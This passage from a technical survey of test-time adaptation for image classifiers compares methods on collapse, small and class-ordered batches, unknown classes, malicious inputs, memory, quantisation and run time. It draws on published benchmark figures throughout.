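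Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard. This gain is presumably relative, since RDumb scores less than 10% there, and may amount to only a few percentage points. The signal also doesn't separate a collapsing model from one whose camera really does see mostly one class, because both produce the same concentrated predictions.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEGA, which adapts to one image at a time and so cannot measure how varied a batch is. Instead, it erases about 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the entropy changes at each step. If the entropy goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.6, the sensitivity is the average change, 0.3. SEGA restores the source weights when a running average of the sensitivity exceeds seven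 times its lowest value so far. It also skips the least sensitive fifth of the images because the model would learn little from them.

Doloriel and colleagues argue that a model close to collapse relies on brittle cues, so erasing part of the image disturbs its predictions more. They present this as a heuristic with empirical support. SEGA's average error on ImageNet-C was 37.1% with a ViT-Base, the lowest in their comparison. But a model that has already collapsed gives the same confident answer whichever part of the image is erased. Its sensitivity to erasure is then close to zero, so SEGA can detect collapse only while it is still developing.

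Doloriel and colleagues also point out that only 10.4% of SEGA's predictions had high entropy, compared with 19.7% for SAR. This difference alone is weak evidence of stability, because collapse also reduces entropy. Their finding that SEGA made fewer mistakes is better evidence.

### Are methods without backpropagation immune?

Some methods, such as LAME and recomputing the batch statistics, are immune to gradual drift because they carry nothing over from one batch to the next. In the CCC results, recomputing the statistics still scores higher than the unadapted model at every level of difficulty after millions of images. But on CCC-Medium, it scores 11 points lower than RDumb, which uses gradients and resets every 1,000 batches.

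Other optimisation-free methods do keep statistics from earlier batches, and these can become outdated even when the weights are frozen. NEO weights all batches equally, so if it processes 50,000 foggy images and then 50,000 noisy ones, half of its final mean still comes from the foggy images. Activation shifting uses a moving average in which the share of old batches falls below 10% after 22 new ones, so it recovers from a change within about 1,400 images.

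T3A's prototypes are more vulnerable because they depend on the model's own predicted labels. Early mistakes could therefore keep lowering T3A's accuracy on a long stream, although the network never changes. FOA's prompt can also drift, since FOA keeps adapting on every batch, as Sójka and colleagues point out.

Methods without a backward pass can also collapse. When Niu and colleagues used CMA-ES to minimise entropy over the normalisation parameters, accuracy fell to chance and the calibration error rose to 99.0%. The model was almost completely certain of predictions that were almost always wrong, as the theory of collapse predicts. FOA's small prompt and its statistics term guard against this, but gradient descent can use the same statistics term.

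Because FOA keeps the model's weights frozen, deleting its prompt and running mean restores the exact source model, however badly adaptation has gone. A gradient-based method can do the same if it keeps a copy of the weights it changes. A copy of the roughly 38,000 affine parameters of a ViT-Base takes up about 150 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. CoTTA would need a copy of the whole network, which it already keeps for its random restoration.

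In either case, something has to trigger the recovery. A timer does not need to detect the failure, but it may start the recovery too late. A detector may miss the failure or mistake a real change in the images for a failure. The model's confidence does not help detect the failure, since Tent's average confidence was above 90% while it misclassified nearly all the foggy images.

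## Small batches, ordered classes, unknown classes and malicious inputs

Most of the results so far come from large batches of shuffled images, all from classes the model knows and none designed to make it fail. Images from a camera or a public web service may violate any of these conditions. The resulting damage depends mainly on what a method lets images share, which may be normalisation statistics, a gradient step, a prompt or a running mean. Of these, only the gradient step involves backpropagation.

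### Small batches

Small batches make batch normalisation statistics noisy. Each channel's mean is averaged over thousands of positions in every image, but these positions all show the same scene, so they are a poor substitute for more images. If half of a channel's variance lies between images and half between positions within an image, the error of the estimated mean is about 0.7σ/√n for n images, where σ is the channel's standard deviation. That is 0.09σ for a batch of 64 and 0.7σ for a single image.

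Using a single image also loses information, because subtracting the image's own mean sets the average of every channel to zero. The next layer can still detect how a feature varies across the image, but not whether this image contains more of it than another.

Blending in the source statistics limits both problems. If they count as N = 16 images, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, which reduces an error of 0.7σ to about 0.04σ. But the layer also corrects only 6% of a real shift in the mean. This fits the results of Schneider and colleagues, where a single image gave only part of the improvement that larger batches gave.

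Other methods try to get more information from a single image. Niu and colleagues list SITA (2021), which estimates the statistics using altered copies of the image, and two methods that mix training and test statistics. MEMO also uses altered copies, but to compute a gradient step.

Layer normalisation avoids noisy batch statistics because it normalises each image separately. Gradient steps on single images are still risky, since each step makes the model more confident in its top prediction and there are no other images to offset a mistake. SEGA shows that such steps can work on a ViT-Base if the method skips some images and resets when necessary.

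FOA has trouble with single images even though it uses neither batch normalisation nor gradients. Its loss compares the mean and standard deviation of the classification tokens in a batch with source values, and one image has no spread to measure. Niu and colleagues therefore propose FOA-I, which receives images one at a time but updates its search distribution only after every I images. It stores the images or their features in the meantime. They tested it with a ViT-Base under Gaussian noise:

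| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.8% | 7.5% |
| Tent, batches of 64 | 60.3% | 13.7% |
| FOA-I, update every 4 images | 62.1% | 3.3% |
| FOA-I, update every 16 images | 62.1% | 2.8% |
| FOA-I, update every 64 images | 61.5% | 2.5% |

Short intervals work slightly better because they allow more updates, 12,500 instead of 782 for 50,000 images. Statistics from four images are noisy, but FOA-I scores all 28 candidate prompts on the same four images, so much of the noise affects every candidate similarly and may not change their ranking. The test covers only one corruption, and it doesn't show how Tent would perform with four images per batch.

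### Class-ordered and mixed streams

A camera at a motorway may see mostly lorries at night and mostly cars in the morning. The batch statistics then reflect the class as well as the corruption, which is why recomputing them failed in the single-class test by Burns and Steinhardt. Larger batches don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the mean for lorries.

NOTE (2022) addresses this in two ways. First, its normalisation layers start from stored statistics and compare them with those of each image. They ignore differences small enough to be due to chance and correct only for the amount beyond that margin. For example, if the stored mean is 0 and the margin is 0.5, the layer uses a mean of 0 for an image whose own mean is 0.3, and 1.5 for an image whose mean is 2. This correction doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Second, NOTE keeps a small memory of past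 images, balanced across predicted classes, and adapts on this memory instead of on the latest batch. If the predictions are wrong, the memory may not be balanced across the true classes.

RoTTA (2023) combines a more robust form of normalisation with a memory of selected images, which it weights by age.

SAR instead relies on the choice of network. Li and Shelhamer (2026) note in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* that SAR's developers discourage batch normalisation and designed the method for group and layer normalisation. With either of these, a run of lorries does not change how the network normalises the next image. The order of classes still affects the gradient steps. If a batch contains only lorries, most steps raise the score for lorries, and the model may favour that class when the cars arrive.

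LAME adjusts each image's prediction toward those of similar images in the same batch. It loses accuracy on shuffled streams because few of those images belong to the same class. It does better when images arrive in class order. In strict class order, with 50 images per class as in the ImageNet validation set, on average more than half of the other images in a batch share a given image's class, so their predictions can correct an occasional mistake. But if the model misclassifies most of a run of images from one class in the same way, LAME spreads that mistake to the remaining images.

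Niu and colleagues tested Tent, SAR and FOA on three kinds of stream with a ViT-Base at severity 5. The table gives accuracy, with the calibration error in brackets:

| Stream | Tent | SAR | FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one corruption at a time | 59.6% (18.5%) | 62.7% (7.0%) | 66.3% (3.2%) |
| Class-ordered | 60.2% (17.7%) | 60.8% (7.5%) | 62.1% (6.6%) |
| 15 corruptions mixed together | 56.9% (29.2%) | 61.4% (14.8%) | 62.0% (4.9%) |

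Niu and colleagues conclude that FOA is stable on such streams. It ranks first on all three streams, but it also loses the most accuracy, more than 4 points on each of the two harder ones. Its lead over SAR shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.3 on class-ordered images and to 0.6 on mixed corruptions.

FOA's source statistics are a likely reason. As on ImageNet-R, they cover classes that are missing from the test images, and the mismatch is greater here because a class-ordered batch contains only two or three classes. This weakness comes from the loss, not the search method, so gradient descent on the same loss would probably share it.

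On the mixed stream, no single prompt or feature shift suits every image, so the ones FOA uses are a compromise. The same is true of the shared parameters in Tent and SAR. FOA is still clearly better calibrated on this stream, since its calibration error rises by less than 2 points while SAR's doubles.

Tent's small gain on class-ordered images is hard to interpret because its average on shuffled images includes its failure on fog. The comparison also omits ETA, CMF and SPA, which beat FOA on shuffled images.

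Real streams often fall between shuffled and strictly ordered. Sreeram and colleagues point to two 2025 benchmarks that cover more of this range. UniTTA generates 36 kinds of stream from a table of transition probabilities, and BoTTA combines changing streams with limited data.

### Unknown classes

A classifier trained on 1,000 classes will eventually receive an image that belongs to none of them. It should reject the image, but softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so the model divides its confidence among wrong classes. Minimising entropy then makes it more confident in one of those classes.

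Li and Shelhamer measured how well adapted models classify known images and reject unknown ones. They added unknown images to corrupted test streams, normally half of each batch, and applied the same corruptions to them. A model rejects an image when its prediction entropy exceeds a threshold. Besides Tent and SAR, they tested three methods designed for such streams:

- SoTTA adapts only on images that the model classifies with high confidence.
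- OSTTA leaves out images on which the model's confidence falls as it adapts.
- UniEnt sorts images into probably known and probably unknown, then minimises entropy on the former and maximises it on the latter.

The results below are for CIFAR-10-C, with corrupted photographs of house numbers as the unknown images. AUROC is the probability that the model is more confident about a random known image than about a random unknown one, so 50% is chance. The last two columns use the threshold that maximizes their average for each method.

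| Method | AUROC | Known images correct, no rejection | Known images correct, with rejection | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 77.9% | 81.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 70.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| SoTTA | 68.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 74.5% | 85.1% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| SAR | 80.9% | 85.5% | 66.1% | 78.5% |
| UniEnt | 87.2% | 84.6% | 65.2% | 89.5% |

Tent improves accuracy on known images by 3.5 points, but its confidence separates known from unknown images less well than the unadapted model's does. SoTTA has the highest accuracy and the worst separation. UniEnt separates the two groups best, but even with UniEnt, rejecting nine in ten unknown images reduces accuracy on known ones from 84.6% to 65.2%. With thresholds chosen for known images alone, the methods reject almost no images.

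The filters that decide which images a method learns from are also unreliable. SAR's filter removed only 9% of the unknown images, OSTTA's 53%, SoTTA's 68% and UniEnt's 77%. Removing more of these images doesn't guarantee better separation, because SAR still had a higher AUROC than OSTTA and SoTTA.

Unknown images that resemble the known ones do less harm to accuracy but are harder to reject. Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.9% without unknown images, 87.2% with images from CIFAR-100-C and 85.3% with house numbers. UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers and 84.6% of the CIFAR-100-C images.

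On ImageNet-C, confidence was almost useless for rejecting images of unknown classes. Li and Shelhamer added corrupted images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-50, AUROC was 43.5% without adaptation and between 41% and 52% with the adaptation methods they tried. The test is especially hard because the ImageNet-O images were chosen for being ones that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to known classes. A ViT-Base adapted with SAR reached 68.5%.

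They also varied the share of unknown images, and tested streams in which these images arrived in separate batches. One unknown batch after each known batch makes an overall share of 50%, and three make 75%, so the two tests can be compared directly:

| Accuracy on known images | 50% unknown, mixed | 50% unknown, separate batches | 75% unknown, mixed | 75% unknown, separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
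| OSTTA | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 26.3% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| SAR, group normalisation | 30.2% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 31.4% |

Li and Shelhamer conclude that methods are very sensitive to batches that mix known and unknown images, but largely insensitive to separate batches. In the table, however, the accuracy of OSTTA and UniEnt seems to depend on the overall share of unknown images and hardly at all on their arrangement. Mixing reduces accuracy for SAR with group normalisation, but SAR with batch normalisation does much worse with alternating batches than with mixed ones.

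The type of normalisation has a clearer effect. When the share of samples from unknown classes in mixed batches rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy fell by 11.2 points with batch normalisation and 6.6 with group normalisation, but rose by 1.1 on a ViT-Base with layer normalisation. Li and Shelhamer call layer normalisation the most stable type in their analysis, but say it is group normalisation in their conclusion. Layer normalisation did best in these figures, although a ViT differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

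Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class lets the model give every class a low probability, so it doesn't have to choose one. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, this raised AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. But Li and Shelhamer first had to retrain the final layer on source data, which is not normally allowed in TTA.

The benchmark includes no backpropagation-free methods, though unknown images can affect them too. Recomputed statistics and the running means of NEO and activation shifting include these images. T3A may add an unknown image to a class prototype if the model's prediction for that image has low enough entropy. FOA's loss includes the prediction entropy of every image in the batch, so it favours prompts that make the model confident about unknown images as well.

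### Malicious inputs

When a model is frozen, a manipulated image can affect only its own prediction. Adaptation can extend the effect to other people's images. If 5% of the images in a batch have activations 40 units higher than the rest in some channel, the batch mean rises by 2, and batch normalisation subtracts that extra 2 from every image's activations in that channel. This happens even without gradient steps. Gradient steps add a second route, because the manipulated images also influence the updated parameters.

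*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-C at severity 3 and batches of 200. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model give a chosen wrong label to a particular image submitted by someone else. In another, the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible on other people's images.

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
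|---|---|---|
| 5: chosen image gets the chosen label | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| 10: chosen image gets the chosen label | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 0: error on other people's images | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| 20: error on other people's images | 79.0% | 75.0% |

Recomputing the statistics, which needs no backpropagation, was slightly more vulnerable than Tent, so avoiding gradients is no protection. The comparison doesn't show that gradients are harmless, because the attack targeted the shared statistics. In a batch, 32 malicious images were enough for a success rate close to 100%, even when the changes to them were almost invisible.

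These results assume an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider this unrealistic for a cloud service. Their attacker knows the original model but not its current parameters, can't see other users' images, and has to submit malicious images while the service is running.

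The table shows the error on other people's images at severity 5, without an attack and under the most damaging attack tested against each method. The malicious images were spread evenly over the stream. ROID, like CoTTA, averages weights over time.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
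| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk from malicious inputs. Their conclusion holds for CoTTA and ROID, but on CIFAR-10-C an attack makes Tent much worse than no adaptation. On ImageNet-C, all four adapted models still make fewer errors under attack than the unadapted one, so the attacks remove only part of the benefit of adaptation.

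Defences can protect either the shared statistics or the updates. Wu and colleagues blended test statistics with source statistics, as others do for small batches. Accuracy on corrupted images held up until the source statistics' weight exceeded 60%. Combining this blend with stored statistics in the last few layers reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% on a standard model. They also used models trained to resist manipulated images. When these models used only the batch's own statistics, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time with 32 malicious images in a batch of 200.

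MedBN (2024) replaces the batch mean with a statistic based on the median. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22 but the median is 3, so a few extreme images have little influence on the median. This protection is lost once malicious images make up half the batch.

To test protection for the updates, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added safeguards one by one. They used one attack with images that the model confidently misclassifies and another with images that leave it very uncertain:

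| Method | Error, confident attack | Error, uncertain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| With entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| With altered copies as well | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| With a slow-moving teacher as well | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The entropy filter works much better against images the model is uncertain about than against those it classifies confidently, which pass through just as the model's own confident mistakes do. Su and colleagues get most of the remaining protection by making the model's predictions consistent between each image and altered copies of it. CoTTA uses both altered copies and a slow teacher, which may explain its resistance. Adding CoTTA's random restoration of weights didn't help further.

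*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends attacks to federated systems, in which models adapt separately for each client. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attacks on individual predictions, and *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that can be added to existing methods.

These experiments mainly concern networks with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation processes each image independently, so an attacker has to work through whatever else the method shares between images. Tent by default predicts before it updates, so malicious images can then only affect later batches. In FOA, they can affect the current batch, because FOA's loss depends on all the images in the batch and determines which prompt is used for everyone's predictions. The size of this effect remains to be measured.

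An operator can also avoid the problem by using a single-image method. Wu and colleagues point out that these methods make each prediction independently but usually perform worse than methods that use a batch, as MEMO did in the comparison with ETA.

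## Memory, speed and hardware

Avoiding backpropagation saves a lot of memory but often makes adaptation slower. Forward-only methods that match good gradient-based methods in accuracy can take several times as long. A microcontroller may have too little memory for a backward pass, while a graphics card that serves dozens of cameras may have enough memory for one but too little time for a slower forward-only method.

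### Memory and batch size

In the FOA paper, Niu and colleagues measured the memory that a ViT-Base uses with different batch sizes:

| Images per batch | Inference only | FOA | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 MB | – | 426 MB | 1,792 MB |
| 8 | 398 MB | 402 MB | 948 MB | 3,282 MB |
| 64 | 819 MB | 832 MB | 5,165 MB | 16,836 MB |

Memory use has a fixed part and a part that grows with the batch. For inference and Tent, the fixed part is about 340 to 350 MB, roughly the size of the model's 86 million weights at four bytes each. Each image in the batch adds about 7.5 MB for inference and 75 MB for Tent, which has to keep activations for the backward pass. With a batch of one image, Tent needs only 80 MB more than inference.

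CoTTA uses about 240 MB of memory per image, plus a fixed amount about four times the size of the model. That fixed amount is consistent with storing a student, a teacher, a copy of the source weights and a gradient for every weight.

On a ViT, Tent could use much less memory without changing its updates. Its loss is an average over images, and layer normalisation processes each image separately. A program can therefore split a batch of 64 into eight groups of 8, add up their gradients and then take one step. Memory should then stay close to the 948 MB that Tent needs for 8 images. This doesn't work with batch normalisation, because each normalisation layer needs statistics from the whole batch.

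FOA needs only 13 MB more memory than inference alone for a batch of 64. The covariance matrix in its CMA-ES search has 2,304 × 2,304 entries and would take about 21 MB at 32 bits, so the search probably ran in the computer's main memory and was not included in the measurement. A small device with a single shared memory would have to store the matrix there too.

Niu and colleagues claim that FOA reduces memory use by up to 24-fold, comparing Tent on a 32-bit model (5,165 MB) with FOA on an 8-bit model (208 MB). At equal precision, FOA uses about a sixth of Tent's memory. The remaining factor of four comes from the 8-bit figure, an ideal estimate they obtained by dividing FOA's 32-bit memory use by four.

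Quantisation produces real savings only when the software stores and multiplies small integers. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, measured 1,601 MB of memory for inference with a 6-bit ViT-Base, almost twice the figure for the 32-bit model in the FOA paper. The likely reason is that research code often only simulates quantisation, rounding numbers to the permitted levels but storing them at full precision.

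### Cheaper backward passes

Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations during the forward pass and recomputes the others during the backward pass. When Zhang and colleagues used it with EATA on a ViT-Base, memory fell from 5,175 to 2,701 MB and accuracy stayed at 66.5%, but the time to process 50,000 images rose from 128 to 226 seconds.

Restricting EATA to the normalisation layers in the last two of the twelve blocks allowed the backward pass to stop there, which reduced memory to 1,468 MB and the time to 73 seconds. Accuracy fell to 59.4%, about what activation shifting achieves without a backward pass.

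MECTA (2023) also reduces the memory needed for backpropagation, but according to Zhang and colleagues it still needs far more memory than methods without a backward pass.

TinyTTA (2024) brings gradient-based adaptation to microcontrollers, small chips with very little memory. It adds early exits, extra classifiers that predict from intermediate layers. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyTTA as running on an STM32H747 microcontroller and able to adapt to one image at a time. However, developers have to train the early exits beforehand and keep the network's normalisation layers, which they usually remove before deployment.

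### Why quantised models obstruct gradients

A quantiser rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step size s and limits the result to a fixed range:

Q(x) = s · round(x/s)

With s = 0.1, the inputs 0.21 and 0.24 both become 0.2. A small change in the input therefore usually does not change the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and no useful gradient passes back through the quantiser.

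Rounding can also erase the update. If a program stores a weight in steps of 0.01, adding 0.0003 leaves it unchanged. Training normally accumulates such small changes in a higher-precision copy of the weights. Rehan and colleagues point out that inference software for microcontrollers omits this copy and the other components needed for gradients.

These obstacles can be overcome. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, rounds numbers in the forward pass but treats the derivative of the rounding as 1 in the backward pass. Cha and colleagues used it to run four gradient-based methods on a 6-bit ViT. Rehan and colleagues also cite a system that trains quantised networks on a microcontroller within 256 KB of memory, partly by updating only some layers. Such systems have to restore the support for computing gradients that ordinary inference software leaves out.

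Forward-only optimisation needs only the value of the loss. Its trial changes must still be large enough to push some activations across a rounding boundary, but a network has so many activations that even a modest change usually does this.

Sójka and colleagues compared forward-only methods on quantised versions of the ViT-Base. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Method | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit |
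|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 54.1% | 47.7% |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 61.5% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| FOA | 65.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| ZOA, 28 passes | 66.3% | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| PACE | 67.0% | 65.0% | 58.1% |

Quantisation only slightly reduces the benefit of adaptation. PACE gains 11.5 points over the unadapted model at 32 bits, 10.9 at 8 bits and 10.4 at 6 bits. PACE also uses the same settings at every precision, while ZOA needs a different learning rate for each.

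The quantised FOA results match those in the FOA paper on all fifteen corruptions, so Sójka and colleagues may have copied them. The FOA paper's experiments apparently reset the model between corruptions, which seems to help FOA. PACE's lead over FOA on quantised models may therefore be larger under equal conditions.

FOA also remains well calibrated after quantisation. Niu and colleagues report an ECE of 3.8% at 8 bits and 5.5% at 6 bits, compared with about 10% for the unadapted models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ZOTTA reached 64.8% accuracy at 8 bits, less than 2 points below its 32-bit result.

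### QuAR: correcting what enters the quantiser

QuAR, the method proposed by Cha and colleagues, targets a problem that exists only in quantised models. Developers fix the range of each quantiser using clean images. If a corruption then halves the spread of a channel's activations, the channel uses only half as many of the available levels, which costs it one bit of resolution. In general, the loss in bits is

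b = log₂(σₛ/σₜ)

where σₛ is the channel's standard deviation on source images and σₜ its standard deviation on test images. In a 6-bit ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, a fifth of the measured channels lost at least half a bit.

QuAR corrects each activation just before it enters a quantiser:

x̂ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[(x − μₜ)·σₛ/σₜ + μₛ]

The term in square brackets gives the channel its source mean and spread, much as AdaBN does, and λ sets how much of the correction to apply. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on source images, but 2 and 0.5 on test images. The full correction turns an activation of 2.5 into 1. With λ = 0.5, which QuAR uses inside the network, the result is 1.75. The weaker correction limits the damage from errors in the estimated test statistics. QuAR applies the full correction only to the features that enter the final classifier.

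The test statistics are running averages, so QuAR needs one forward pass per batch and no search. It reduced the share of channels that lost half a bit or more from 20% to 7%.

Cha and colleagues tested a 6-bit ViT-Base on 5,000 images per corruption, with resets. They ran the gradient-based methods with the straight-through estimator:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
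| Unadapted | 47.7% | 6.0 ms | 1,601 MB |
| NEO | 51.4% | 6.0 ms | – |
| FOA, 2 passes | 50.4% | 13.0 ms | – |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 51.4% | 12.3 ms | – |
| QuAR | 54.4% | 6.6 ms | 1,601 MB |
| Tent | 50.1% | 11.3 ms | 9,159 MB |
| EATA | 52.8% | 11.4 ms | 9,160 MB |
| SPA | 59.1% | 31.2 ms | 23,450 MB |

With so few passes and such short streams, NEO, which only subtracts a running mean from the final features, does as well as ZOA's search for parameters and takes half the time. These figures are not comparable with PACE's, which come from ten times as many images and up to 28 passes per batch.

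QuAR beat the best alternative without backpropagation by 2.3 points at 8 bits and 4.0 at 3 bits. At 3 bits, it raised accuracy from 28.4% to 36.0%. QuAR also improved the full-precision model by 3.8 points, compared with 6.7 at 6 bits, so roughly half of its benefit may be unrelated to quantisation.

QuAR's accuracy depends heavily on which blocks it corrects. It normally corrects activations only in the last four. When Cha and colleagues corrected the first four instead, accuracy at 6 bits was 32.1%, far below that of the unadapted model, and correcting all twelve gave 31.9%. They attribute this to errors in the correction that grow through the later layers. ZOTTA, by contrast, works best when it updates early layers. It can check each change against a loss computed from the whole network, whereas QuAR corrects each layer without checking the effect on later ones.

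SPA shows that backpropagation can still give the best accuracy on a quantised model, but it uses 15 times as much memory as inference. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, all four gradient-based methods ran out of memory with batches of 64. Tent, SAR and EATA needed just over 9 GB on the larger graphics card, so they would probably fit with smaller batches. QuAR ran on the Jetson and increased inference time by 7%.

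### FORGE: adaptation on a microcontroller

Before they deploy a convolutional network on a microcontroller, developers usually fold each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it. With fixed statistics, normalisation is just a multiplication and an addition, so new convolution weights can do the same job:

W′ = W·γ/σ

b′ = β − μ·γ/σ

Folding batch normalization layers into the preceding convolutions makes the network faster without changing its output, but it removes the layers that AdaBN would correct. Rehan and colleagues found that recomputing batch statistics improved the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C by 20.1 points when the network still had these layers, but gave no improvement after folding.

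FORGE relies on a property of the folded layer. On clean training images, each channel of its output has mean β and standard deviation |γ|, just as the output of the original normalisation layer did. FORGE stores these two numbers and keeps a running mean m and standard deviation v of the channel's output during use. It then corrects each output y:

ŷ = (y − m)/v · |γ| + β

If β = 1, γ = 2, m = 4 and v = 3, an output of 7 becomes (7 − 4)/3 · 2 + 1 = 3. With the same statistics, this gives exactly the result that AdaBN would have given before folding. The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C are accordingly close:

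| ResNet-20 | Accuracy | Runs on the folded 8-bit model? |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, 8-bit | 50.4% | yes |
| FORGE, 8-bit | 71.3% | yes |
| AdaBN, 32-bit | 70.7% | no |
| Tent, 32-bit | 75.0% | no |

Rehan and colleagues found that processing an image on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller without adaptation took 286 milliseconds and 121.7 millijoules. FORGE added 22 milliseconds and 8.3 millijoules, about 7% more of each. Its statistics take up 12 KB, compared with the 192 KB that ordinary inference uses for activations. The convolutions use only integers, but FORGE converts their outputs to 32-bit numbers for the correction and then converts them back.

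A microcontroller normally processes one image at a time, so FORGE has to average its statistics over many images. For a batch of B images, it gives the new statistics a weight of B/640, which is 0.1 for a batch of 64 and about 0.0016 for a single image. The average therefore always covers roughly the same number of images. With a fixed weight, the method failed on single images.

FORGE slightly reduces accuracy on mild corruptions. To prevent this, Rehan and colleagues compare the model's average confidence with and without the correction at the start of a stream, and turn the correction off if it doesn't raise confidence. This check prevented all accuracy losses on CIFAR-10-C. On a harder benchmark with 200 classes, the correction improved accuracy on every corruption but lowered confidence, so the check turned it off every time, losing an average accuracy gain of 11 points.

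### Run time

A backward pass takes slightly longer than a forward pass. In the FOA paper, a ViT-Base on an RTX 3090 graphics card processed 50,000 images in 119 seconds without adaptation and 259 seconds with Tent. FOA took 255 seconds with two candidates per batch and reached the same 59.6% accuracy as Tent. With 28 candidates, it reached 66.3% but took 3,386 seconds, almost an hour. MEMO, which runs 64 backward passes per image, took more than 11 hours.

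Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a faster card, an RTX 4090, and included stronger gradient-based methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Time for 50,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 54 s | 819 MB |
| Tent | 59.6% | 123 s | 5,165 MB |
| EATA | 66.5% | 128 s | 5,175 MB |
| DeYO | 68.2% | 180 s | 5,351 MB |
| ZOTTA, 2 passes | 61.7% | 114 s | 824 MB |
| ZOTTA, 10 passes | 66.6% | 559 s | 825 MB |
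| FOA, 28 passes | 66.3% | 1,648 s | 832 MB |
| ZOTTA, 28 passes | 67.6% | 1,561 s | 828 MB |

ZOTTA is more accurate than Tent when both are given the same time. ZOTTA needs more than four times as long as EATA to match EATA's accuracy, and FOA needs almost thirteen times as long, but both use about a sixth of EATA's memory. EATA is faster because it uses a backward pass, which gives the gradient for every parameter with little more compute than one extra forward pass.

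A device could test all 28 candidates at once, but it would have to process 28 × 64 = 1,792 images together. At 7.5 MB per image, this would take almost 14 GB of memory, more than Tent needs. Testing the candidates together would save time only if the hardware had capacity to spare.

PACE saves time mainly by ending its search early. Sójka and colleagues found that FOA took 11.6 hours on all fifteen corruptions and PACE took 5.4, a reduction of 53%. Without the stopping rule, PACE took 10.3 hours. The relative times are more reliable than the hours themselves, because Zhang and colleagues' measurement implies that FOA takes less than 7 hours on the same model of graphics card.

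The saving depends on how long each corruption lasts. PACE searched on half of the batches, or about 25,000 images per corruption. If conditions changed every few thousand images, it would rarely be able to stop searching. Testing fewer candidates also saves time. With six instead of 28, PACE took 0.6 hours, but its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.8%.

On a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, PACE processed 13 images per second once it had stopped searching, while FOA processed 0.45.

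### Tempora: accuracy under time limits

In most benchmarks, the next batch arrives only after a method has finished adapting. Tempora, by Sreeram and colleagues, instead lowers a method's measured accuracy for the time it loses. Its main experiments use a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4080, where ordinary inference takes 38.7 milliseconds per batch of 64.

Tent and ETA take about 97 milliseconds per batch, CMF 160 and SAR 195. All four produce their predictions after 41 milliseconds and spend the remaining time on the update, which delays the next batch. AdaBN makes no such update and finishes in 41 milliseconds.

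ETA is no faster than Tent, although it learns from fewer than half of the images. Zhang and colleagues also found EATA slightly slower than Tent. The program probably still runs the backward pass for the whole batch and gives the rejected images zero weight.

Tempora has three measures of usefulness. The first, discrete utility, applies to streams such as surveillance video, where batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any batch it can't process in time:

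U = (share of batches served) × (accuracy on those batches)

At full load, a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about the rate of 53 cameras recording 30 frames per second each. ETA takes 97.7 milliseconds per batch, so it serves only 41.0% of the batches. Its accuracy on those is 45.6%, so its utility is 0.410 × 45.6% = 18.7%, barely above the unadapted model's 18.2%. AdaBN serves 97.2% of batches at 31.7% accuracy, for a utility of 30.8%. To match that, ETA would need 75.1% accuracy on the batches it serves.

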